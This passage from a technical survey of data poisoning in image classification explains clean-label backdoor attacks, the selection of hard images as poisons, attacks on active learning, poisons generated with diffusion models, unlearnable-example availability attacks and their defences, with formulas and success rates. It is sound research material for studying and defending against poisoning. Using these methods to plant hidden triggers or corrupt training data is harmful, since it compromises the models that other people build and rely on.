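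| Poisoned training image | Evidence from the picture | Weight the trigger must gain | Truck's total with the trigger | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bird | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| Blurred bird | 0 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Bird altered to resemble another class | −4 | 8 | 2 | 88% |

Only the third kind of poison makes the trigger strong enough to outweigh a clear picture of a truck. The example assumes the network can't fit the altered birds any other way. A real network could memorise each of them separately, but a single rule about the trigger fits hundreds of images at once.

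### Two ways to make an image harder

Turner and colleagues' first method uses a generative network $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture. For a training image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from another class, they search for the lists $z_1$ and $z_2$ whose pictures come closest to the two originals. They then generate a picture from a point between the two lists:

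$$x=G\bigl((1-\tau)z_1+\tau z_2\bigr)$$

With $\tau=0$, this gives an approximate copy of the original image, and with $\tau=1$ an approximate copy of the other image. They used $\tau=0.2$, so a frog moves a fifth of the way towards a horse but should still look like a frog.

The second method is adversarial perturbation, which is normally an attack on finished models. Using a separate network that they had already trained, the researchers look for the small change that most increases the loss under the correct label:

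$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x',y;\theta)$$

They limited the total size of the change to $\varepsilon=300$, equivalent to changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 of 255 brightness levels. Both methods add the trigger last and keep the original label.

With adversarial perturbation, 75 poisons (1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the dataset) gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The baseline without perturbation was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisons. Larger perturbations work better but are easier to see. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the study, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry report that 75 poisoned aeroplanes gave success rates above 70% when the perturbations were at least twice as large, compared with almost 0% for the baseline. At twice the size, a few of the images already looked mislabelled.

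Interpolation was less effective, particularly when the researchers allowed larger changes. They suggest that interpolated images, like the blurred bird in the table, contain little evidence for any class. Adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation, since a little noise made the attack stronger but enough noise to hide nearly everything in the picture made it weaker.

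Turner and colleagues also checked that the network was using the trigger by planting a backdoor with 300 altered car images. During training, the loss on these images with the trigger was similar to that on clean images or lower. It stayed high throughout training when the same images were tested without the trigger, so the network had not learned to recognise the altered cars from their content. When every image in a class was poisoned, the network misclassified all test images of that class that lacked the trigger.

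### How visible the trigger has to be

The standard trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner. Random cropping and flipping during training made it almost useless. Repeating the pattern in all four corners fixed this, and cropping and flipping then increased the success rate, perhaps because they make the classification task harder. The attack also worked with a much fainter pattern if there were at least 300 poisoned images. Nobody has to review the image at test time, so the attacker can use the pattern at full strength. Whenever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded almost every time.

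Turner and colleagues' attack did much worse in a later test. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) limited the total change to each pixel, including the trigger, to 16 brightness levels. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on each of three architectures. Turner and colleagues' own faint version had repeated the pattern in all four corners and limited only the overall size of the perturbation, which may explain some of the difference. Making images harder seems to help only if the trigger is also clear enough for the network to learn.

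### Selecting images by their gradients

Since datasets already contain many hard images, an attacker may not need to make any. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counts how often a network forgets each poisoned image, meaning that it classifies the image correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers could discard up to 40% of the poisons, removing only those the network never forgot, with almost no effect on the attack, so its success depended mostly on the harder images.

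*Sleeper Agent* describes a backdoor attack whose trigger never appears in the training images. The attacker first picks the images of the target class with the largest gradient norm, $\lVert\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x),y)\rVert$, on a surrogate model. These are mostly images that the surrogate fits badly. The attacker then uses gradient matching to make them imitate images that contain the trigger and have the wrong label.

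On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a limit of 16 levels, this selection raised the success rate from 34% to 63%. Retraining the surrogate on the poisons several times while making them raised it from 34% to 59%, and the two together reached 85%. Selection probably helps because gradient matching compares only the directions of gradients. A poison made from an easy image can have a gradient that points the right way but is too small to move the weights much.

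The attacker doesn't have to alter images of the target class. When Souri and colleagues took the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, the attack still succeeded 42% of the time with 500 poisons and 67% with 1,500.

Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that choosing images by loss, gradient size or forgetting also improves clean-label attacks that use a visible trigger. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) criticises this line of work for choosing the images separately from the trigger, since the best images may depend on the trigger.

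### Finding hard images with only one class

All of these selection methods require a model trained on every class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an attacker who supplies the images for a single class, as a botanist might for a local plant species, and knows nothing about the other classes, the victim's architecture or the training procedure.

One of their selection rules uses a public pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features $z$. The distance between two images depends on the angle between their features, and an image's score is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the same class:

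$$d(x_i,x_j)=1-\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert},\qquad s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,x_i)$$

The attacker adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores, which look least like the rest of their class. The method requires no training. The researchers used $k=50$ in their main experiments, though $k=5$ did slightly better.

Under the other rule, the attacker combines images from the attacker's class with images from an unrelated dataset, trains a surrogate to tell them apart, and chooses the images from the attacker's class with the highest loss. The outside images can keep their own classes or form one large class.

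The table shows success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned aeroplanes. The triggers were a checkerboard pattern, a cartoon picture blended in at 20% opacity, and faint stripes across the whole image. For comparison, the bottom row shows Gao and colleagues' loss-based selection, which uses all ten classes.

| How the attacker chose the images | Checkerboard | Cartoon | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
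| At random | 45% | 38% | 61% |
| Distance, with features learned without labels | 92% | 53% | 81% |
| Distance, with features learned from ImageNet labels | 92% | 61% | 85% |
| Loss, with outside images in several classes | 81% | 57% | 81% |
| Loss, with outside images in one class | 81% | 57% | 79% |
| Loss, with a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 | 88% | 58% | 81% |

Selection helped with every trigger, and an attacker who saw only one class did about as well as one who saw all ten. Nguyen and colleagues report a larger advantage over Gao and colleagues' method for the cartoon trigger, but the 66% they give for their own method matches their result with 1,000 poisons. With 500 poisons, selection using features learned without labels did slightly worse than Gao and colleagues' method.

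The attacker needs access to only part of the class. With 250 poisons and the striped trigger, choosing from a fifth of the aeroplane images still raised the success rate from 45% to 69%.

The strongest evidence that difficulty is responsible is that deliberately choosing easy images makes the attack less successful than choosing at random. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned only 25 CIFAR-10 images, using an optimised trigger pattern from an earlier attack called Narcissus. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with easy images, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones, averaged over three runs. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the striped trigger succeeded 3% of the time with easy images, 14% with random ones and 39% with hard ones.

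The gains were smaller on a traffic sign dataset, whose images look very different from the photographs used to pretrain the networks. With 10% of one class poisoned, distance-based selection raised the success rate of the striped trigger on ResNet-18 from 48% to at most 57%, and the checkerboard trigger's success rate never exceeded 11%. On VGG19, selecting by loss with several outside classes did worse than random selection for two of the three triggers.

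Images chosen with a convolutional network also worked against a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, selection raised the success rate of the checkerboard from 11% to 47% and of the stripes from 36% to 45%. The transformer's accuracy of almost 99% suggests that it was pretrained, so these results are weak evidence about transformers trained from scratch.

These experiments are also relevant to ordinary datasets, where an everyday object can act as the trigger and should have more effect if it appears in hard photographs. If a few unusual pictures of dogs all include a pair of jeans, a network may learn to associate jeans with dogs, whereas jeans in typical dog pictures would probably have much less effect. Nguyen and colleagues did not test objects that were already in the photographs, and their results don't show that the hard images did any harm before the trigger was added.

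### When the victim looks for hard images

Labelling images is expensive, so some developers use active learning, in which the current model picks the unlabelled images that people should label next. It usually picks images about which it is most uncertain. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.33 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Two other measures are the gap between the top two probabilities, called the margin, and the top probability itself, called least confidence.

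An attacker can exploit this by making poisons that the model is uncertain about, as Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then distorted the test images with noise, blur and similar effects until the network misclassified them. The distorted images formed the unlabelled pool. Over ten rounds, the system chose 10% of the pool for labelling and trained on the chosen images.

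The attacker starts with the images of the target class that have the highest entropy and adds a trigger, here a striped pattern. The trigger can change the model's uncertainty, so the attacker also tries random edits, such as blur or brightness changes, and keeps the version with the highest entropy. The attacker repeats this search up to 15 times. The labels remain correct. In the main experiment, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the pool.

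| How the system chose images | Poisons chosen, no search | Poisons chosen, after search | Attack success, no search | Attack success, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |
| Entropy | 29% | 89% | 30% | 44% |
| Margin | 15% | 36% | 21% | 30% |
| Least confidence | 29% | 96% | 27% | 48% |

Random selection picked up about a tenth of the poisons, as expected when the system labels a tenth of the pool. Selection by entropy or least confidence picked up about three times as many without the search and nearly all of them with it. The success rates after the search were close to the 46% that Zhi and colleagues measured when they forced every poison into the first round.

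Starting from an image the model is uncertain about is not always enough to get a poison selected. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the researchers used poisons like those of Turner and colleagues. Without the search, selection by entropy chose only 2% of the poisons, compared with 13% for random selection, probably because the trigger and perturbation had made the model more confident. With the search, selection by entropy chose 62%.

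Poisons can also fail after they get into the training set. On photographs of house numbers, poisons of the same kind succeeded only about 10% of the time, no better than chance with ten classes, even when all of them were in the training set.

The attack also requires access to the model that will choose the images. When Zhi and colleagues made the poisons on a different architecture, or on the same architecture with different starting weights, the system chose them about as often as random selection would. They found that different models were uncertain about different images. This seems at odds with *Wicked Oddities*, where one network's features identified useful images for several others. But Zhi and colleagues' pool contained only distorted images that one network had misclassified, and entropy near a decision boundary varies more between networks than distance from the rest of a class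 does.

Active learning favours ambiguous and unusual photographs, so it probably also collects natural poisons at a higher rate than random selection does. The study doesn't test this, and such photographs may still improve accuracy overall.

### Generating base images to suit the target

Selection can find only existing images. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* describes a method for making new base images for a particular attack. Souri and colleagues call it Guided Diffusion Poisoning. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Guided Diffusion Poisoning has three stages.

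In the first stage, the attacker steers the diffusion model while it generates images of the poison class. At step $t$, the model estimates how much of the current image $x_t$ is noise, which also gives an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished picture. The attacker calculates a loss $\ell$ on that estimate and adjusts the noise:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(\hat x_0)$$

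Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise and $s(t)$ sets the steering strength. The extra term treats anything that raises the loss as noise, so the model removes it. Part of the loss measures whether a classifier would give the image the right label. The other part, with a very low weight, is the gradient-matching objective of *Witches' Brew*. Each image has to match the target's gradient by itself, whereas in the original attack the errors of different poisons can cancel.

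In the second stage, the attacker uses the results as base images for an ordinary *Witches' Brew* attack, which alters their pixels within the usual limit. In the third, the attacker keeps only the poisons that best match the target's gradient and uses them to replace random training images from the same class.

This table compares the full method with *Witches' Brew* on random base images. All the networks are ResNet-18, trained from scratch.

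| Dataset | Poisons | Pixel limit | Random base images | Generated base images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 16 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 12 | 0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 16 | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 16 | 20% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 8 | 10% | 50% |

Each rate comes from only ten pairs of a target and a poison class, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap as large as 70% to 20% would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But generated images did better in every row, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

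It is less clear which stage causes the improvement. Souri and colleagues generate many more poisons than they use and discard the weaker ones, but they don't report how well random base images do with the same filtering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing among more candidates.

The method also improves other attacks. On a six-layer network with 200 poisons, generated base images raised the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 20% to 60%. In backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, 50 generated images succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 29% for *Sleeper Agent*. On ImageNet, 100 generated images succeeded only 14% of the time, but this was still higher than the 3.5% for *Sleeper Agent*.

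The attacker still benefits from knowing the architecture. Attacks using 50 poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 37.5% of the time against the larger ResNet-34, and even 100 poisons succeeded only 14% of the time against MobileNet-V2. The attacker also needs a diffusion model trained on similar data, which requires access to most or all of the training set, or to a model someone else trained on it.

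### What people saw

To check that the generated images matched their labels, Souri and colleagues mixed 500 of them with 500 natural CIFAR-10 images and asked annotators to sort them into the ten classes. The annotators gave the intended label to 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones.

The higher figure for generated images is unsurprising, because the classifier's guidance favours pictures that clearly belong to their class, while CIFAR-10 contains many small, unclear photographs. So the generated images, unlike the odd images that *Wicked Oddities* selects, do not work by being hard for people to recognise.

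The annotators saw the base images from the first stage, before the pixel changes, so the test shows that the diffusion model produces correctly labelled pictures, but not that people would accept the finished poisons. Changes of up to 16 levels can be visible, as Souri and colleagues acknowledge, though they would rarely hide what a picture shows.

### Whether the generated images act as natural poisons

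Before the attack changes their pixels, the generated images look much as a natural poison should. They are ordinary-looking pictures with correct labels, and they tend to share colours with a target from another class. Birds generated for different targets look different from one another. The training images with the most negative weights in *Datamodels* also tend to resemble the test image.

One could test whether the base images do harm by themselves by training networks on them without the second stage and counting how often the target is misclassified. Souri and colleagues report no such experiment in their main results or appendix, and the smallest pixel limit they tested was 8 levels. Their results therefore do not show that an ordinary-looking, unperturbed image can reproduce the effect of a natural poison.

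The results for different limits give a rough indication of how the base images would perform unaltered. On CIFAR-10, success with 50 poisons fell from 70% to 10% when the limit was reduced from 16 levels to 8, which suggests that the base images alone would rarely change a prediction. On ImageNet, it fell only from 50% to 40%, a difference of one target in ten. The base images may matter more there, but extrapolating to a limit of zero would be a mistake, because a limit of 8 levels still lets the attacker alter a large photograph in many ways.

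The filtering is less of an obstacle to comparing natural and synthetic poisons, since a dataset of a million photographs also contains a huge number of candidates. But 50 or 100 strong candidates are unlikely to push a model towards the same mistake on the same image by accident. The closest natural equivalent is still the groups of negative-weight images that Ilyas and colleagues removed.

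## Altering a whole training set so that it teaches little

An availability attack lowers accuracy on all test images, unlike the targeted and backdoor attacks described above. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every CIFAR-10 training image so slightly that people would hardly notice, and kept the correct labels. Networks trained on these images did worse than random guessing. The main proposed use is defensive. People who publish photographs could alter them first so that others gain little by training on them.

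### Pushing every image towards another class

An availability attack is a two-level problem, like the targeted attacks, but Fowl and colleagues avoid simulating the victim's training. They train one network on the clean images, fix its weights $\theta^*$, and change the pixels of each image $x_i$ to raise that network's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta^*)$$

Each change $\delta_i$ is at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Turner and colleagues used the same kind of adversarial perturbation to strengthen a trigger, but here there is no trigger. In a second, class-targeted version, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance:

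$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(x_i+\delta_i,\,g(y_i);\,\theta^*)$$

The function $g$ replaces each class with another. In CIFAR-10 it shifts each class three places down the list, so the network classifies every aeroplane as a cat.

The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Any wrong class, 4 levels | 40.14% | 45.07% |
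| Any wrong class, 8 levels | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Chosen wrong class, 4 levels | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Chosen wrong class, 8 levels | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise with the same limit lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 90.52%, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the result. The attacker had used only ResNet-18, but the attack also lowered accuracy to between 6% and 11% on four other convolutional architectures.

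The first version is less reliable. On ImageNet it tends to push images from many classes into the same few classes, and features that appear in every class don't help a network predict labels. Results also vary between attempts, and the figures in the table come from one of the better attempts.

### The same images with different labels

The networks easily learned to classify the altered images. ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of their original versions. Either the altered images were too unlike real photographs for anything learned from them to transfer, or they contained useful features attached to the wrong labels.

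Fowl and colleagues kept the altered images and replaced each label with the class that the first network now assigned to the image. Test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. The altered images therefore contain plenty of information about real photographs, but most of their original labels don't match the classes the network assigns to them.

A trained network's labels might carry information regardless of what the pictures show. To test this, the researchers had the first network label photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a new network on the labeled photographs. It reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, above chance but far below 78.98%.

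They also removed every cat photograph from the relabelled, class-targeted training set. The only images labelled "cat" were now altered aeroplanes, yet the trained network could recognise real cats. It failed on real frogs, because the features it needed to recognise them had been in the cat photographs.

A later experiment supports the same explanation. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) kept the features of a network trained on images of this kind and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 69.99%, compared with 35.97% using the features of an untrained network. This is useful as a diagnosis but not as a defence, since a whole network trained on 5,000 clean images alone reaches about 82%.

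An ordinary label error, such as a photograph of a fish labelled "dog", is obvious to a person, and a well-trained network will usually predict a different label. But if a photograph of a dog is altered to resemble a cat only to a network, the label "dog" still looks correct to a person, so the crowd workers who checked ImageNet's labels would have accepted it. The closest natural images are correctly labelled photographs that networks misclassify, such as horses against the sky. These natural errors and oddities are scattered across a dataset, whereas the class-targeted attack makes the same substitution in every image of a class. Accuracy can therefore fall below chance, because the network learns to associate cat features with the label "aeroplane" and then applies that label to real cats.

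### Making images too easy

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) (a different team from MetaPoison's), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had already tried the opposite approach. They add noise that lowers the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

The method trains a network for a few steps, changes the images so that the network predicts the correct labels more easily, and repeats this until the network makes almost no errors. The rationale is that an image with almost no loss has almost no gradient. By the earlier formula for one training step, noise that raises the probability of the correct label from 70% to 99% reduces the image's effect on the network by a factor of 30.

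A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered in this way reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images when each image received different noise, and 16.42% when every image in a class received the same noise.

### Shortcuts

The network still has to find some way of predicting the labels, so "nothing left to learn" can't be the whole explanation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that it learns the noise. They separated the noise from the images, gave it the images' labels, and trained a linear model, which computes only a weighted sum of pixels for each class. The model fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% of the noise from both versions of the adversarial attack, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

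They then made noise of this kind without using a network or any images. They generated a cluster of random points for each class, enlarged each number into a block of pixels, and reduced the strength of the result until it was hard to see. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached only 13.54% test accuracy, which is strong evidence that an easily learned pattern is enough to keep a network from learning much from the images. Making the noise for 100 ImageNet classes took less than three seconds, while the earlier methods took more than seven hours.

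The shortcut account is similar to the earlier explanation of natural shortcuts such as the eyeglasses, but it doesn't fully explain the attack of Fowl and colleagues. A network that relied only on an artificial pattern would perform at chance on clean test images, which lack the pattern. Their attack pushes accuracy well below chance, and the errors follow the attacker's chosen substitutions, so the network must have learned features that real photographs also contain.

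| Training image labelled "dog" | What the network associates with "dog" | Likely prediction for a clean cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, mislabelled | Cats | "Dog", if there are enough such errors |
| Dog altered to resemble a cat | Cat features | "Dog" |
| Dog with error-minimising noise | The noise | Close to a guess |

The pattern doesn't have to be one that a linear model can learn. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes noise in which each value is a weighted sum of neighbouring values, with different weights for each class. For example, suppose each number in a row is 1.5 times the previous number minus 0.5 times the one before that. A row that starts with 2 and 4 then continues with 5 and 5.5. A filter with the weights −0.5, 1.5 and −1 gives zero on any three consecutive numbers, whatever the starting values. Convolutional networks are built from such filters,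 so they can identify the rule even though the noise differs from image to image.

ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached only 11.75% test accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear model could fit only 39.58% of the noise, less than it could fit of clean images. The noise can be made without a surrogate model, and the same ten rules worked on three datasets. Doubling or halving the noise leaves the filter's output at zero, which may be why blending training images together, a common form of augmentation, didn't counter the poisoning.

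### Patterns that networks learn quickly

If the noise works as a shortcut, it should matter whether the network learns it before learning what the pictures show. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared 25 kinds of altered CIFAR-10 training set. For each, they recorded how many passes through the data the network needed to bring its training loss below 0.5, and its highest test accuracy during 100 passes. Peak test accuracy was lower for the sets that the network learned faster.

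| Alteration | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen wrong class, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-minimising, different for each image | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Four coloured squares, the same for each class | 24.51% | 11.45% |

The final accuracy in the top row is close to the 7.25% that Fowl and colleagues reported, so a second set of poisons reproduced their main result. But a victim who stopped training after eight passes would get a much better model. Four faint coloured squares, chosen at random for each class, protected the data better against early stopping.

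The relationship is a correlation across very different kinds of noise, so it doesn't prove that speed causes the harm. Stopping early also requires some clean images to detect when accuracy peaks. A victim who checked accuracy only on altered images would probably see it keep rising.

### Adding clean images

These attacks fail to lower overall accuracy if the victim has even a modest share of clean images. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

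| Alteration | Share of images altered | Clean images alone | Clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| Error-minimising | 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| Error-minimising | 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% |
| Autoregressive | 95% | 74.97% | 62.69% |
| Autoregressive | 80% | 87.90% | 83.28% |

With Fowl and colleagues' method, leaving 10% of the images clean raised accuracy from about 6% to 85%. When they altered half of the dataset, including those 25,000 images in training lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Most of these images are therefore useless to the victim, but they do little harm to a model that has enough clean data. Autoregressive noise did more harm, although the 62.69% figure varied by several points between runs.

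Someone who wants to protect their own photographs may only need to make them useless for training. Huang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained model recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. The adversarial method lowered the figure for the 50 people to 8%.

This protection depends on the model having no unaltered photographs of the person. It was also much less effective for face verification, where a system compares the features of two photographs instead of choosing from a list of names. The model could learn good features from the other 10,525 people and apply them to the 50.

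### Adversarial training

A victim with no clean images can use adversarial training. This method repeatedly alters the training images to raise the loss, which teaches the network to ignore faint patterns, including the attacker's.

Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under their attack from about 7% to 83.01%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later got 85.32% for the same attack, 85.64% for error-minimising noise and 84.09% for autoregressive noise. Adversarial training on clean images gave 87.16%, so almost all of the remaining loss came from the defence itself. That loss can be much larger. On clean ImageNet photographs, adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

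*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposes noise that stays easy to learn even after the victim's changes. The attacker minimises the loss under adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\rho}\;L(x_i+\delta_i+\rho_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the change made during adversarial training. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% on this data by adjusting the training settings.

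They also found a simpler way to remove noise that is the same for every image in a class. They trained a linear model on the altered images, which learned the noise, then subtracted the part of every image that matched the model's weights. This restored accuracy to 89.98% for the class-wise version of error-minimising noise, but only to 14.74% for the adversarial attack. Neither adversarial training (12.22% accuracy) nor subtraction (39.43%) worked on a dataset that combined error-minimising noise with one strongly altered pixel per class. So no single method undoes every alteration, though a victim can try several.

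### Protection in 2025 and 2026

Most early tests assumed that the victim would train from scratch. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) argues that people who use images without permission typically start from a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this setting on CIFAR-10 by retraining all layers of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Alteration | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
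|---|---|---|
| None | About 95% in other studies | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

A pretrained network already has useful features, so it relies less on the shortcut. When the researchers replaced more of its layers with random ones, the protection became stronger again. The comparison does not include Fowl and colleagues' method.

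BAIT, Li and colleagues' method, looks for a pattern for each class that works much like a backdoor trigger. For the class "dog", for example, it finds a pattern that makes a pretrained network predict "dog" for pictures of other things, then adds it to the dog pictures. The pattern is strong enough to compete with features the network already has. BAIT kept accuracy down to 27.48% when the victim saved the images at JPEG quality 20 out of 100. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images compressed as heavily. Because BAIT uses one pattern per class, a method that removes class-wise noise might also defeat it.

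Attackers can also use a publicly available protection tool to learn how to remove its protection. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who has a few unprotected images similar to the protected ones, such as photographs that other guests took at a party. The attacker runs these images through the tool, trains a diffusion model to turn the protected versions back into the originals, and applies the model to the protected collection. This restored nearly all of the data's usefulness for training.

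In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works on preventing or removing learning. They concluded that the protections are often fragile under common training methods and augmentation. They also found that small changes to a trained network's weights can recover knowledge that its low test accuracy did not reveal.

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) guarantees, with high probability, an upper limit on test accuracy. But the limit covers only particular classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the victim's training may produce a classifier outside that group. The owner also can't update photographs that other people have already downloaded, so the protection has to withstand future methods. On the current evidence, altering photographs may make unauthorised training less convenient but won't reliably prevent it.

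## How attack success is measured, and why averages mislead

The success rate of a targeted or backdoor attack depends heavily on the networks, training settings and test images researchers use to measure it. Feature collision, for example, succeeded in 92% of trials under conditions close to those of its original paper, but in only 4% when the victim used a more modern network. Even within one experiment, an average success rate of 79% can combine many attacks that always work with others that usually fail.

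### Retesting four attacks

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, retested four attacks on CIFAR-10: feature collision, Convex Polytope, Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, and the hidden trigger backdoor. The last is a relative of feature collision whose poisons don't show the trigger but match the features of images that do. They recreated each attack's original conditions as closely as they could, except that they chose the target, the base images and the network at random for every trial. They then changed one condition at a time, running about 100 trials for each test.

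| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Random crops and flips, stochastic gradient descent | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | Same as original | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
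| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | Same as original | 2% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

Most of these changes make the test more realistic. Nearly everyone who trains an image classifier crops and flips the images, and few people still use the small AlexNet on which feature collision did so well. In the original transfer-learning tests, the victim's network had often already trained on the images that the victim used for retraining. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the network on CIFAR-100 instead, Convex Polytope improved but the other attacks did much worse.

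The results for flipped targets matter for attacks on physical objects, because an attacker who wants a system to overlook a particular car can't control the angle from which a camera will see it. If feature collision fails 93% of the time when the target image is mirrored, it would probably fail at least as often on a new photograph of the same car.

Some of the drops are less informative than others. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell to 1% with a trigger in one corner of the image, but Turner and colleagues had already found that cropping and flipping stop this trigger from working, and that repeating it in all four corners solves this. They also designed the attack for training from scratch, so its 2% success rate with a pretrained network is unsurprising.

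The recreated conditions also differed from the originals. Shafahi and colleagues had reported success rates of 53% and about 60% for feature collision with 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, compared with 92% in the new test. That test used 20 passes of retraining instead of 10, which may explain part of the difference.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that success changes dramatically with the pair of classes, but their evidence for this is weaker. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with the original pair, planes and frogs, and 92% of the time with random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% and 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

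### One benchmark for all attacks

The same study proposes a benchmark that sets every attack the same task. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and can use one network. In the transfer learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim starts from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. The test that trains from scratch uses the full dataset with 500 poisons. The TinyImageNet tests allow 250 poisons.

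In this table, "known" means the victim uses the attacker's pretrained network, and the "unknown" figures are averages over two architectures the attacker has not seen. The figures for training from scratch on CIFAR-10 are averages over three architectures, including the attacker's.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
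|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% | 100% | 11% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

No attack reached 12% success against an unknown pretrained network. The ranking of the attacks also changes between tests. Bullseye Polytope was far behind gradient matching when the victim model was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but slightly ahead on TinyImageNet, with 11 successes to 8 in a test of only 25 trials. The paper's appendix also gives lower figures for some of the same tests, such as 24% instead of 33% for Convex Polytope, so small differences in this table mean little.

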